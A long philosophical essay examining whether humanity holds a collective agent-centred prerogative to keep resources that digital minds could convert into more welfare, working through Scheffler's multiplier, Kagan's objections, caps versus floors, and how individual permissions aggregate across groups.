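# Collective agent-centred prerogatives and humanity's permission to keep resources that digital minds could use better

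## The conflict between human interests and minds that gain more from the same resources

An agent-centred prerogative is a moral permission to give one's own interests and projects more weight than they have from an impartial standpoint, and so to do less than the best. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler coined the term, but most people already believe in such a permission. They think that someone who could save several strangers by giving up her own life does no wrong if she keeps it. A collective agent-centred prerogative would be the same kind of permission held by a group. It might allow humanity to keep its resources rather than surrender them to minds that run on computers and would gain far more from them.

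The conflict is easiest to see when a fixed supply of energy can either keep people alive or run such minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. These figures are only illustrative. If a month of life is worth about as much to each of these beings, the energy provides 120 months of life when it runs the digital minds and one month when it sustains the human. Anyone who cares only about the amount of good life in the world would give the energy to the digital minds, but it is much less clear that the people who live on that energy are obliged to give it up.

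### Digital minds and super-beneficiaries

Here, a digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose interests matter morally in their own right. A detailed emulation of a human brain might qualify, and so might an AI system with a very different design. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, instead count any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* applies the term to any AI system that shows enough evidence of mattering morally to deserve some consideration, if only as a precaution. That broader definition is useful for deciding when to be cautious, but a conflict of interests over resources requires a system that actually has welfare, since a system without it loses nothing when people keep the electricity.

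This philosophical worry predates the technology. In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick raised it against utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. He imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose by it, and objected that the theory seems to require that everyone be sacrificed to them. The passage is part of a discussion of animals, and Nozick immediately added that people may be utility monsters relative to animals, always gaining more than the animal loses.

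Derek Parfit, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite on this point, granted that it is hard to imagine a single utility monster whose life is millions of times as good as the best human life. But he noticed that large numbers of beings lead to a similar result, and a population can, in principle, be very large. Shulman and Bostrom consider the word "monster" pejorative and use "super-beneficiary" instead for a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They distinguish this from a "super-patient", a being whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status than humans. Many philosophers doubt that a status above the human one is possible. The conflict over resources does not depend on such a status, because a super-beneficiary may have the same moral status as a human and still get more well-being from the same kilowatt-hour.

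Why think such beings feasible? Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes, of which four carry most of the case.

- **Copying.** Software copies exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it. A human baby takes nine months to arrive and many years to grow up, while a copied digital mind is mature from the start. A handful of affordable minds could become an immense population within a fraction of a human lifetime, and every member would have a claim of its own.
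- **Cost of living.** A digital mind needs no food, housing or transport, and it does not age or fall ill. Virtual goods can meet many of its needs, and these tend to cost less than physical ones.
- **Subjective speed.** Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think thousands of times faster than people do. If lived time is what counts, one calendar year could then hold thousands of years of life. Extra speed takes extra hardware, but they expect the returns to stay close to proportional until the technology nears its limits.
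- **Hedonic design.** Evolution shaped human pleasure to serve reproduction, and boredom and satiety cut it short. It also had reason to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, since a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of offspring and no single meal has as much at stake. Engineers would be free to leave these features out, and, more speculatively, to build minds capable of pleasures beyond the human range.

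The remaining routes include minds with preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist, and minds of a size that turns computation into well-being more efficiently than a human-sized brain does. Low running costs matter on almost any theory of well-being, but these routes depend more heavily on which theory one holds. Someone who identifies well-being with pleasure will not count the satisfied wish about stars as a benefit, and some who identify it with satisfied preferences exclude wishes they consider unreasonable.

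Shulman and Bostrom infer from the number of routes that super-beneficiaries would become feasible once technology matures, since only one route has to work. This inference is fair, but the nine routes are not fully independent. They all presuppose that a computer can have welfare, so if that is false, they all fail.

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, and the median respondent put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%. Most respondents doubted that super-beneficiaries, defined as individuals with more than a thousand times the welfare capacity of a human, would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind. That definition requires far more than using resources more efficiently than humans do. Respondents were also asked about the collective welfare capacity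 of all digital minds, assuming that the first is a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median estimates implied that this capacity could equal that of a billion humans within five years. Large numbers of ordinary digital minds would therefore be enough to produce the conflict. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who already regard digital minds as likely or important.

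Whether any present AI system has welfare is unsettled. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, assessed the language models of 2024 under thirteen views of consciousness and found that the evidence counts against their being conscious, but not decisively. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several philosophers who think a system might have welfare or moral standing without consciousness. The whole argument about resources therefore depends on some future system having welfare, and it includes no claim about whether current systems do.

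### The utilitarian conclusion

Impartial welfare is the total of everyone's well-being, with equal interests counted equally no matter whose they are. A nurse who has one dose of painkiller and wants to maximize impartial welfare will give it to a patient with kidney stones rather than one with a mild headache, even if the patient with the headache is her cousin. Giving interests equal weight can therefore mean giving out medicine unequally, because the dose goes to the patient it helps most.

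Among human beings this way of counting usually favours spreading resources out, because a loaf of bread does more for a hungry person than for a well-fed one. Super-beneficiaries weaken that tendency. More energy can always run another copy, or run an existing mind faster, and the last unit may do nearly as much good as the one before it. Suppose, in line with the illustration above, that each unit of energy yields 1 unit of welfare when humans use it and 120 when digital minds do. If there are N units and humans keep x of them, total welfare is

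120(N − x) + x = 120N − 119x.

Each unit that humans keep lowers the total by 119, so the total is highest when they keep none (x = 0). The humans then die, but this doesn't change the result, because the loss from their deaths is smaller than the digital minds' gain.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that simple utilitarianism, assuming everyone complies with it, implies that humanity ought to transfer all its resources to super-beneficiaries and perish if it is no longer useful to them. People would survive only while they produced more welfare for others than their upkeep took away. They do not recommend this outcome, and prefer a compromise that reserves a small share of resources for humans.

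The result also assumes that the super-beneficiaries already exist. Before they do, a person may accept Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people, and so deny any duty to create them. Nicholas Agar went further and argued that humans have a moral reason to oppose creating beings whose claims would outweigh their own. Once the minds exist, Narveson's view largely stops being a reason to discount their interests. Those who run faster or live longer on the extra energy benefit from it, so even a person who cares only about existing beings must count that gain. If the extra energy goes into making new copies, the question of whether there is any duty to create them remains.

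An ordinary principle of equal treatment is enough to set human interests against those of digital minds, so rejecting utilitarianism does not remove the conflict. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income, funded by taxes, to offset the unemployment that advanced AI causes. If digital minds have at least as good a claim to the payment as humans and multiply quickly, an equal payment to everyone would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Adjusting the payment to give everyone an equal benefit would not solve this, since the same money might buy a digital mind a year of life and a human a day.

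### Requirement, permission and partiality

People who resist the utilitarian conclusion usually start by distinguishing what is best from what morality requires. An act is required if not doing it would be wrong, as with repaying a debt, and permissible if doing it is not wrong. Under utilitarianism, the act that produces the most well-being is required, and any act that produces less is forbidden.

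Common moral opinion recognises supererogatory acts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) describes as roughly those that are morally good but not strictly required. The entry credits J. O. Urmson's 1958 article "Saints and Heroes" with starting the modern debate. Urmson objected that the traditional sorting of acts into obligatory, permitted and prohibited had no place for a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the people around him. Archer's *Heroic Supererogation* gives a civilian case, in which a passer-by hears cries from a burning building and risks her life to go in. She deserves admiration, but it seems wrong to blame another passer-by who stays outside. On a wide definition, small favours and courtesies are also supererogatory, but the heroic cases matter most for the conflict with digital minds, because humanity stands to lose something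 on the scale of a hero's sacrifice.

Giving away property can also be supererogatory. Shulman and Bostrom note that deontological theories, which judge acts by more than the good they do, often treat giving away one's own possessions as going beyond duty and redistributing other people's possessions as impermissible. This distinction is clear for a single donor but less clear when the donor is humanity, since any decision to hand over everything would dispose of resources belonging to people who never agreed to it.

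An agent-relative reason is one that refers back to whoever has it. Anyone has some reason to see that a hungry child eats, but the child's father has the further reason that the child is his. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that parents can have special obligations to their own children while recognising that other people's children have the same moral status. Such partiality therefore need not rest on a belief that one's own child is worth more, and a person might likewise favour humans over digital minds without thinking humans superior. The father's reason can bind him, so that he acts wrongly if he neglects his child for the sake of two strangers, whereas a prerogative leaves its holder free to make the sacrifice or decline it.

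### The argument for keeping the resources

With these notions in hand, the case for humanity's permission runs in four steps:

1. An individual may decline to give up her life, or most of what makes it worth living, even when the sacrifice would produce more impartial welfare.
2. This permission extends from individuals to humanity as a whole.
3. Keeping resources that digital minds could use better does not pass the limits of the permission.
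4. Therefore humanity may keep the resources.

The conclusion is only that humans would not act wrongly by keeping their resources, even though the world would contain more welfare if the digital minds had everything. It does not imply that humans matter more than digital minds. Humans would also be permitted to give their resources away, and a humanity that did so might deserve the same admiration as Urmson's soldier.

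A committed utilitarian will reject the argument from the start, because she thinks the passer-by who stays outside the burning building does wrong whenever going in would have had the better expected result. Most people will disagree with her, but for them the argument runs into trouble when it moves from the individual to humanity. The passer-by would be risking her only life, and that decision is hers to make. Humanity is some eight billion people, many of whom could give up a good deal without losing anything they live for, and it is far from obvious that humanity as a whole can hold a permission.

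Even if humanity can hold an agent-centred prerogative, the claim about its limits is open to doubt. Most people sympathise with a woman who refuses to die for five strangers. They would sympathise less if there were a million strangers, and hardly at all if she stood to lose only her savings. The number of digital minds who stand to benefit could grow as large as the available hardware allows. It also matters how people acquired the resources and what keeping them involves, because being permitted to withhold help does not by itself make it permissible to take what belongs to someone else or to do harm.

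## How one person's permission to do less than the best works

Scheffler (1982) named the agent-centred prerogative in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*. Consequentialists, including utilitarians, rank outcomes impartially from best to worst and hold that everyone must always bring about the best outcome she can. Scheffler's "hybrid" theory keeps this ranking but allows a person, within limits, to do something worse that suits her better. She may still always do what is best overall.

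Consequentialists can find room for some self-concern without any such change. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, observed that people usually know their own needs better than those of strangers and can meet them more easily, so the world may go best if each person looks mainly after herself. Scheffler distinguishes this argument from his own. Sidgwick's argument permits people to look after themselves only while doing so is efficient. Super-beneficiaries are by definition better than humans at turning resources into well-being, so the argument would not permit humans to keep resources from them. A prerogative, if there is one, still applies when somebody else could use a person's resources better.

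### The rule

Scheffler considers a crude permission under which everyone must do what is best half of the time and may do anything they like the rest of the time. He rejects it, partly because it would split each person into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist, and partly because it would permit any cruelty during the free half. He proposes instead that a person may always give her own interests more weight than anyone else's, up to some fixed multiple.

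Call that multiple M. A woman prefers option P, but another option, A, would be better overall. Let L be what other people lose, on balance, if she does P rather than A, and let C be what she herself loses if she does A rather than P. She may do P if

L ≤ M × C

for every better option A that is open to her. The "M times" wording comes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Scheffler's original sentence, taken literally, compares the difference between two quantities with a proportion, and Kagan (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, supplied the formula that he thought Scheffler must have meant. Scheffler used the same multiplier in a later essay, where he described his proposal as a "very rough gesture" and its mathematical precision as artificial.

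A gift to charity might lower the giver's well-being by 10 units and raise other people's by 500. If M is 100, she may decline, because 500 is less than 100 × 10 = 1,000. If M is 20, she has to give, because 500 is more than 20 × 10 = 200. A utilitarian would tell her to give in either case, since the gift raises total well-being by 490. Setting M at 1 gives the utilitarian's verdicts, and letting M grow without limit gives those of an egoist, who never has to give anything up for anyone. The prerogative lies between these. M is the most weight she may put on her own interests, and she may put less. If she makes the gift when she could have declined, her act is supererogatory.

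The words "every better option" matter because an act can be permissible when compared with the best option but not when compared with another. Suppose the same woman could instead make a smaller gift, from which she would lose 1 unit and others would gain 400. With M at 100, she may still refuse the large gift and make the small one, because the large gift would bring others only 100 units more and take another 9 from her. But she may no longer give nothing, since 400 is more than 100 × 1. Someone who may refuse to give up nearly everything can therefore still have a duty to give up something, and humanity would be in the same position if it could help digital minds while giving up little.

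The rule also applies to each further gift. If M is 20 and there is always another charity that could turn her next donation into 500 units for others, she must keep giving until the next donation would make her 25 units worse off. She will probably reach that point, because each gift hurts more as she gets poorer, but by then she may have lost a great deal.

Money is a bad measure of what she loses. Scheffler counts any damage to the agent's interests, including psychological damage, and notes that people tend to mind giving up something they already have more than going without something they have never had. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, describes the permission more broadly, as covering whatever a person naturally wants, even if that is someone else's well-being at the expense of her own narrow interests. On his account, a mother who keeps money for her son's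 education uses the permission just as much as one who keeps it for herself.

Scheffler suggests that a person who makes a promise ordinarily loses the permission to give her own interests more weight than those of the person she promised, and he would say the same of other voluntary obligations. People who deliberately create digital minds might take on such an obligation, as parents do. The formula also doesn't distinguish between failing to help and doing harm, and Kagan objects that it would let people harm others for their own gain.

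The prerogative can be added to any ranking of outcomes. Scheffler favours one in which a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. If humans were badly off while digital minds flourished, that ranking would favour leaving humans some resources even without a prerogative. The two kinds of protection are easiest to keep apart when outcomes are ranked by impartial welfare alone, as in the calculation about energy.

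### A multiplier or a cap

A different kind of permission would cap what anyone can be required to lose, however much good the loss would do. Scheffler's formula has no such cap, although he leaves open whether some sacrifices are too great for morality ever to require.

Either form can require an act that the other lets a person refuse. With a multiplier of 100, the donor who would lose 10 units by giving, while others gained 500, may decline. With a cap of 50 units, she must give, because her loss is below the cap and the gift does more good than harm. The results are reversed for a woman who could save many people by giving up her life, if she would lose 1,000 units and they would gain 1,000,000. Under the multiplier she must die, since her loss can justify a loss to others of no more than 100,000. Under the cap she may refuse however much the others would gain, because her loss exceeds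 50.

Both results are uncomfortable. With a multiplier of 100, the same woman would have to die so that 100,001 people could each enjoy one unit of mild pleasure. With a cap of 50, she could let a city burn rather than lose 51 units. The cap also has to cover a long period, something like a whole life. If it applied separately to each sacrifice, a hundred sacrifices of 10 units each could take 1,000 units from her without any of them reaching the cap.

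A cap also differs from a floor, which sets how well off a person must be left. Someone with 1,000 units would keep at least 950 under a cap of 50, but might have to give up 900 under a floor of 100. In *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins calls it controversial to suppose that what is too much to ask depends on how much good the sacrifice would do, and she contrasts this view with an absolute floor that no obligation can breach. In *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997), Tim Mulgan sketched a prerogative that keeps Scheffler's general approach but drops the fixed ratio, to avoid an objection he had raised against Scheffler's version.

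Among humans, the choice of form rarely matters much, because few people are ever in a position to help millions by ruining themselves. It matters a great deal when the beneficiaries are digital minds, because any finite multiplier can be outweighed if enough of them stand to gain. People who want humanity's permission to hold against any number of digital minds therefore need a cap or a floor, and an argument for it.

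### Why anyone should have the permission

Kagan complains that most moral philosophers rely on the common feeling that morality's demands have a limit, without defending it. His complaint is especially strong in the case of digital minds, because the feeling is about individual humans, and any deeper justification for it might not apply to a group.

One well-known defence comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that utilitarianism attacks a person's integrity, by which he meant a close connection between what she does and what she most cares about. A utilitarian must treat a project she has built her life around as one satisfaction among others, and drop it whenever dropping it would produce a better total. In a passage Scheffler quotes, Williams says she becomes "a channel between the input of everyone's projects, including his own", and a decision about what is best. Collins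 reports that Williams later described "ground projects" as giving meaning to a life and providing a reason for living it. Raising a family or finishing a dictionary might be such a project.

Scheffler thinks Williams's complaint is partly right, but doubts that Williams has identified the part that is. On almost every moral theory, people should abandon their projects if things get bad enough. A lexicographer, for example, should leave her desk when the neighbours' house is on fire. In Scheffler's view, only consequentialism forbids her ever to give her dictionary more attention than its value to the world would justify. Yet she cares about the dictionary because it is hers, and far more than any impartial ranking would warrant, as people generally do with their own projects.

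Scheffler's own rationale starts from the fact that each person has a point of view from which she makes plans, forms attachments and judges what is good or bad for her. This point of view is independent of the impartial standpoint, in that she cares about her projects beyond the value they add to the impartial total. Scheffler argues that a moral theory should take account of this fact, and that permitting people to favour their own projects is a reasonable way to do so.

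A consequentialist can reply that she already takes account of the personal point of view. She counts the suffering of people who have to abandon their projects, and she aims for as many people as possible to carry out their plans successfully. Scheffler calls this the maximisation strategy. His own liberation strategy lets the personal point of view affect what its owner may do, beyond its weight in the total. In a conflict with humans, digital minds would presumably have projects too, and there might be vastly more of them, so maximising the number of successful plans would favour them. Only the liberation strategy could leave humans free to keep what they have.

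Scheffler claims only that a prerogative is one rational response to the independence of the personal point of view, given one understanding of why that independence matters. He does not claim to have refuted consequentialism. He also admits that his rationale does not settle what form the prerogative should take, and that it would fit an egoist's version as well as his own.

In lectures published in 1980, which Kagan examines in detail, Thomas Nagel distinguishes reasons that apply to everyone from agent-relative reasons. If he has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. If he badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, he has a reason to practise, perhaps just as strong as his reason to be rid of the headache, but other people have little or no reason to care whether he does. He explains the difference by separating desires that come over us, like the desire for pain to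 stop, from ambitions that we adopt. When a person's agent-relative reasons are strong enough, they can outweigh the reasons that everyone has, and she may practise the piano instead of promoting the general good.

If Nagel is right, the distinction also applies to the claims of digital minds. A digital mind's suffering would give everyone a reason to relieve it, but its ambition to prove a theorem would give a reason mainly to the digital mind itself. People would therefore have much less reason to hand over energy for the theorem than for the relief. Kagan is not persuaded that the distinction holds. He accepts that nobody else shares the would-be pianist's desire, but he finds no explanation in Nagel of why it should therefore give other people no reason to help. Something might be worth having only because somebody wants it and still give everyone a reason to help that person get it.

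Garrett Cullity gives a less obvious argument, which Collins summarises. Suppose you want to get in touch with a long-lost friend, and I can help you without giving up much. It seems that I ought to help, but I could hardly have a duty to help you do something you were not permitted to do, so you must be permitted to contact your friend. Consistency then requires that I may pursue similar projects of my own. In general, people may pursue whatever projects others would have a duty to help them with.

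An advantage of this argument is that it starts from a duty to help, as does Peter Singer's well-known case for giving a great deal to the poor. Singer begins with the judgement that anyone should ruin a pair of shoes to save a drowning child. Someone who trusts her judgement about the child has no obvious reason to distrust her judgement about the friend. I think most readers will feel that the argument's weak point is the step from a permission in easy circumstances to a permission in hard ones. Even if you may telephone your friend, it doesn't follow that you may fly out to see her when the fare would have saved a life. Liam Murphy would instead limit what morality demands of each person to a fair share of the effort.

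Cullity's argument also favours digital minds. If they have friendships, people may have a duty to help them maintain these, and digital minds would then have permissions of their own. Scheffler's argument applies to them too, since a digital mind with projects has a personal point of view. Humans therefore could not claim a prerogative for themselves alone. Digital minds that already own resources might also decline to give them up.

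### Whether cost can make a sacrifice optional

Kagan, the most persistent critic of this view, expanded his challenge into a book, *The Limits of Morality* (1989), where he calls the usual defence of the permission the appeal to cost. According to that defence, a person may decline to do what is best because it would require too great a sacrifice from her. Consequentialists also count her loss, but they give it the same weight as anyone else's. Defenders of the permission still have to explain how a loss smaller than the good at stake can release a person from having to bear it.

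Kagan's article shows why this is hard to explain. An adequate explanation has to account for three ordinary beliefs. A person may refuse to make a large sacrifice. She may also make it, and would deserve praise if she did. And she must accept a small sacrifice when a great deal depends on it, as with the shoes and the child. David Heyd, who wrote a 1982 book on supererogation, held that reasons to pursue one's own ends and reasons to promote the general welfare cannot be compared in strength. That would explain why a person is free to choose between them, but Kagan points out that it leaves no way for the child's life to outweigh the shoes. Nagel's reasons can be compared, so the child's life can outweigh the shoes. But if a woman's reasons to stay alive outweigh her reasons to save five strangers, then she goes against the stronger reasons when she saves them, and it is unclear why she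 is permitted to do so.

Kagan's criticism of Scheffler is simpler. People care disproportionately about their own projects, and the liberation strategy responds by permitting them to act accordingly. Kagan asks why that response is rational. The fact that people will favour themselves anyway is not enough to justify it, since the same argument would permit anything people are bound to do. And if the personal point of view really deserved moral independence, only egoism would grant it in full. Scheffler wants to grant it in part, and Kagan finds no reason in Scheffler's book for stopping there.

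He offers two possible repairs. The first is that a general duty to promote the good may motivate people too weakly to count as a genuine requirement. The second is that commitments and close relationships may be valuable, and people could not have them without some freedom from the impartial standpoint. In the article he is unsure whether either can be defended, and in the book he rejects both. He answers the argument from motivation by saying that people are unmoved largely because they have only a pale idea of others' suffering, and that they would care a good deal more if they saw it as vividly as their own troubles.

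A defender of the permission can reply that a reason may either require an act, so that ignoring the reason would be wrong, or merely justify it, so that acting on the reason is acceptable. The danger to the passer-by's life justifies her staying outside the burning building, but it does not forbid her to go in. If reasons of self-interest justify acts much more strongly than they require them, all three ordinary beliefs can be true together. The need of the people inside would normally require her to help. The risk to her life is enough to justify staying outside, but a ruined pair of shoes would not be.

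Scheffler's multiplier already has this structure, since it permits a person to give her own losses extra weight but does not require her to. I do not think this reply fully answers Kagan, who can ask why self-interest should be able to justify an act without requiring it. But it does refute his charge that the ordinary beliefs are incoherent, which was the more damaging part of his case.

The burden of proof is also less one-sided than Kagan suggests. He starts from the requirement to do what is best and asks for a justification of any permission to do less. Scheffler argues that consequentialists must also defend the idea that a person's point of view should affect what she may do only through its weight in the total good. Utilitarians who find that idea obvious will not be moved, and other people will probably go on trusting their judgement about the burning building. For the argument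 about humanity, though, an unexplained judgement is less useful than an explained one. If the individual permission rests only on how clear it seems when one person faces one sacrifice, the only way to extend it to a group is to find that the judgement is equally clear there.

### How large the multiplier should be

Nobody has a principled method for setting the multiplier M. Scheffler raises the question in a footnote but does not answer it, remarking that almost anyone who is neither an egoist nor a consequentialist faces it. His rationale cannot settle it, because it does not rule out even the egoist's unlimited multiplier.

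That leaves judgements about cases, which still allow a wide range of values for M. Kagan says that most people believe they would not have to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, and most would agree with Singer about the shoes. Suppose the shoes are worth $100, the life saved is worth 10,000 units, and every $100 is worth one unit to the rescuer. If she may keep her $10,000, which is worth 100 units to her, M must be at least 100. If she has to sacrifice the shoes, M must be below 10,000. Any value in that range fits both judgements, and different assumptions about the units would move the whole range up or down. The two judgements may also concern different things, since the child is drowning in front of her and the stranger may be far away.

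This much uncertainty is tolerable in everyday life, where people can get by with a rough sense of what is reasonable. It is more serious when the multiplier determines whether a whole population may keep its resources. The ratio of what digital minds would gain to what humans would lose could easily fall inside the range, and then these judgements don't settle whether humans may keep them. People also can't settle it by choosing a higher multiplier for losses to digital minds than for losses to other humans, because M measures how much a person may favour herself over anyone else, including a digital mind with the same moral status as a human.

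### What a group would need

When one woman declines to give, the sacrifice she refuses would have been her own. In a group, the people who decide may not be the ones who would make the sacrifice. A parliament might refuse a sacrifice that would have fallen on people who had no say in the decision, or who would willingly have made it. Anyone who defends a collective prerogative must therefore specify whether it belongs to humanity itself, to the governments that act for it, or to each of some eight billion people individually.

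The holder of the permission must also have something that serves as a personal point of view. Scheffler's argument depends on a being with concerns of its own, which it does not reach by adding up everyone's interests, and Williams's depends on projects that give someone a reason to live. Each person in a crowd waiting for a train has a point of view, but the crowd itself does not obviously have one. If humanity has none either, these two arguments support a permission for its members but not for humanity as a whole.

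The permission also requires a loss to whoever holds it, measured on the scale that the permission uses. If humanity gave up half its energy, the loss might be ruinous for some people and hardly noticeable for others, and a total would hide this difference. It also matters whether the end of a culture, or of the human species, is a loss beyond what it does to individual people. Bennett's broad account of the permission would let each person count such an ending among her own losses only if she cared about it.

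The permission needs a limit, or it becomes egoism on behalf of a group. A multiplier might be the same for humanity as for one person, in which case the size of the group would not change the ratio, because M would apply to the group's loss just as it applies to one person's. A cap is harder to extend to a group. Fifty units is a real sacrifice for one woman but negligible for eight billion people, so anyone who proposes a cap for humanity has to say whether it is a fixed total or an amount for each member.

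## Whether the permissions of many people add up

Individual permissions do not always combine into a collective one, and even when they do, eight billion people may have no more protection than one person. This is a problem for the simplest argument for extending the permission to humanity, which is that if each person may keep her share of the energy, then all of them may. That argument does not require showing that humanity has a point of view of its own.

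### Ten bystanders and one child

Suppose ten strong swimmers are standing beside a pond in which a child is drowning. One rescuer is enough, and a second would only get in the way. So each swimmer may stay out of the water if another is going in to rescue the child. It does not follow that all ten may stay out, because then the child would drown. Each swimmer's permission depends on someone else going in, so none of them has it if all ten stay out.

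We can explain this case without any special claim about groups, because once everyone can see that nobody is going in, each swimmer fails in her own duty to the child. In harder cases, people seem to act wrongly together even though each acts rightly given what the others are doing. *What We Together Ought to Do* (Dietz 2016) describes two industrialists who each own a supply of a certain chemical. If both release it into the air, it will reverse global warming, and if neither does, millions of people will die. If only one does, there will be too little of the chemical to neutralise its own dangerous properties, and the result will be far worse than global warming. If both are stubborn and will hold back whatever the other does, each is right to hold back, because releasing a single supply would be a catastrophe. Yet it seems obvious that they should not both hold back.

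Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, discusses a case with the same structure. Following Jackson's *Group Morality* (1987), he notes that two people can have an alternative together that neither has alone. He sees no contradiction in saying that each acts rightly while the two together act wrongly, just as several people can each be weak but strong together. He does not extend this to blame, which he thinks only individuals can deserve. *Non-distributive blameworthiness* (2009) adapts an old example of Jackson's to argue the opposite, that several people's acts can be blameworthy together even when none of them is blameworthy on its own.

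Philosophers disagree about how much depends on such judgements about groups. In his 1984 book, Parfit called it a mistake to ignore the effects of what people do together, but he withdrew this charge in his 1988 paper. There he argues that only individuals make decisions, so it is enough to tell each of them what to do in view of what the others will probably do. Dietz thinks that groups, even unorganised ones, have reasons of their own, provided their members could agree to act together. He includes reasons for a group to benefit itself, which would help a defender of humanity's permission. But he also includes reasons to make outcomes better, so the group's interests would still have to be weighed against the gains to digital minds.

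A defender of the simple route can answer that the permission to avoid a great sacrifice, unlike the swimmers' permission, does not depend on someone else helping. The passer-by outside the burning building may stay outside even if nobody else will go in. If ten people are outside and climbing the stairs would probably kill any of them, all ten may stay outside.

This answer works only if acting together would not greatly reduce the burden on each rescuer. Suppose the ten are beside a river so fast that a lone swimmer would probably drown, but a chain of ten people with linked arms could reach the child and merely get wet. Each may stay on the bank if the others refuse to link arms, but they may not all stay. According to *Distributing Collective Obligation*, a member of such a group is not excused just because she reasonably believes the others will not do their part. She must also be ready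 to do hers in case they do. She meets this condition if she has taken off her coat and is calling to the others, but not if she is standing by, relieved that nobody has moved.

Giving to digital minds may also be a smaller sacrifice for each person when everyone does it. Someone who gives up half her income on her own falls behind her neighbours in the competition for housing, but she keeps her place if they give up half of theirs too. In other respects, each person's sacrifice grows with the number of givers. If one couple chooses not to have children, it makes little difference to anyone else's old age, but if every couple chose this, the last generation would have nobody to look after it. What one person would lose by giving alone is therefore a poor guide to what each would lose if everyone gave.

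People who keep their energy also can't plead that their own contribution would make no difference, because each contribution can run some more digital minds whatever other people do. The plea is true in some other cases, as when someone doesn't vote and her side would have lost anyway. Parfit pictures better outcomes as higher ground on a map, and people in such cases as standing in a flat valley, where no single person's step takes her any higher. On that map, everyone who could contribute energy to digital minds is on a slope.

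### Group size under a multiplier and under a cap

Suppose that N people would each lose c by giving up their resources, and that digital minds would gain b from each person's contribution. If the N people count as a single agent whose loss is the total of theirs, the multiplier M lets them refuse when

N × b ≤ M × N × c.

N appears on both sides, so it cancels:

b ≤ M × c.

This is the same test that applies to one person, so a billion people in this position may refuse to give if and only if one person may. A loss to eight billion people counts for more against the claims of digital minds than a loss to one, but the digital minds' gain has grown by the same factor, so the larger numbers don't strengthen the case for humanity.

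When people's losses differ, adding them up can seem to give some people a permission that they lack individually. Suppose each of a hundred people could make a contribution worth 1,000 units to digital minds. Ninety of them are rich and would lose 2 units each, while the other ten are poor and would lose 200 units each. Let M be 50 for illustration. Individually, the rich must give, since 50 × 2 is 100, which is less than 1,000, and the poor may refuse, since 50 × 200 is 10,000. Together the hundred would lose 2,180 units, and 50 times that is 109,000, which is more than the 100,000 that digital minds would gain. So it seems that all hundred may keep everything, including the rich, but only because the losses of the poor are counted with theirs.

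They may not, because Scheffler's rule compares what people do with every better option. One better option is for the ninety to give and the ten to keep what they have. This would bring digital minds 90,000 units at a cost of 180, and 90,000 is more than 50 times that cost, which is 9,000. The summed test can therefore differ from the individual one only when the choice is all or nothing, for instance if the digital minds needed a single power station that could be built only if everyone contributed.

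If no one can be required to lose more than K units, the size of the benefit also doesn't matter, because the test compares a person's loss, c, only with K. If one woman may keep her life however much good her death would do, then each of eight billion people may keep theirs. Their permissions do not depend on what anyone else does, so they can all use them at once, unless they could help together in some way that involves a smaller loss.

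Even if there is a cap on what each person must give up, the total demand on humanity can be very large. If K is 50 units, again only for illustration, eight billion people might together have to give up as much as 400 billion units. Such a cap might protect everything that makes a person's life worth living and still require humanity to give up most of its wealth.

### The energy for one human month

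In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, one month of human life uses as much energy as 120 months of digital life. If a month is worth the same to each being, c is 1 and b is 120, so humans may keep the energy if the multiplier M is at least 120 and would have to give it up otherwise. For all eight billion people, a month's energy could support 960 billion months of digital life instead of eight billion months of human life, so the threshold is still 120.

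This seems to change completely if digital minds think a thousand times faster. If subjective time is what matters, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, the 120 months become 120,000, or 10,000 years of experience for each human month. Humans could then keep the energy only with a multiplier of at least 120,000. Such a multiplier would permit a person to keep one month of her own life rather than give a month to each of 100,000 strangers, which few people would accept.

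But a faster mind needs more hardware, at first roughly in proportion to its speed. If the energy needed rises in the same proportion, a mind that runs a thousand times faster uses as much energy as a thousand slow minds, so the same energy supply still produces 120 months of experience for each human month. Reaching 120,000 months would require hardware that is a thousand times more energy-efficient, which is a separate assumption from greater speed.

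Even the figure of 120 is an assumption. Mathers points out in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive than humans, apart from an implicit appeal to the falling price of computer hardware. If a digital mind needed as much energy as a human, the ratio would be 1. Moving energy from humans to digital minds would then do no additional good, so humans would not need a prerogative to justify keeping it.

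### Sharing the burden

Acting together makes some duties much lighter. Suppose that ending a famine costs $1 billion. A thousand donors would have to pay $1 million each, but a hundred million donors would pay only $10 each. Each new donor reduces what the others owe, because the victims need only a limited amount of food. Once they all have enough to eat, the benefit b of a further donation falls to zero and the duty to give ends.

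Digital minds differ from famine victims in this respect, because people can keep copying them as long as there is hardware to run the copies. If another million humans contribute their energy, another population of digital minds can use it, so the first million still owe as much as before. Shulman and Bostrom expect that such population growth would make claims to public support "effectively insatiable". The demand on each person would fall only if returns on energy began to diminish, or if everyone who could benefit already had enough.

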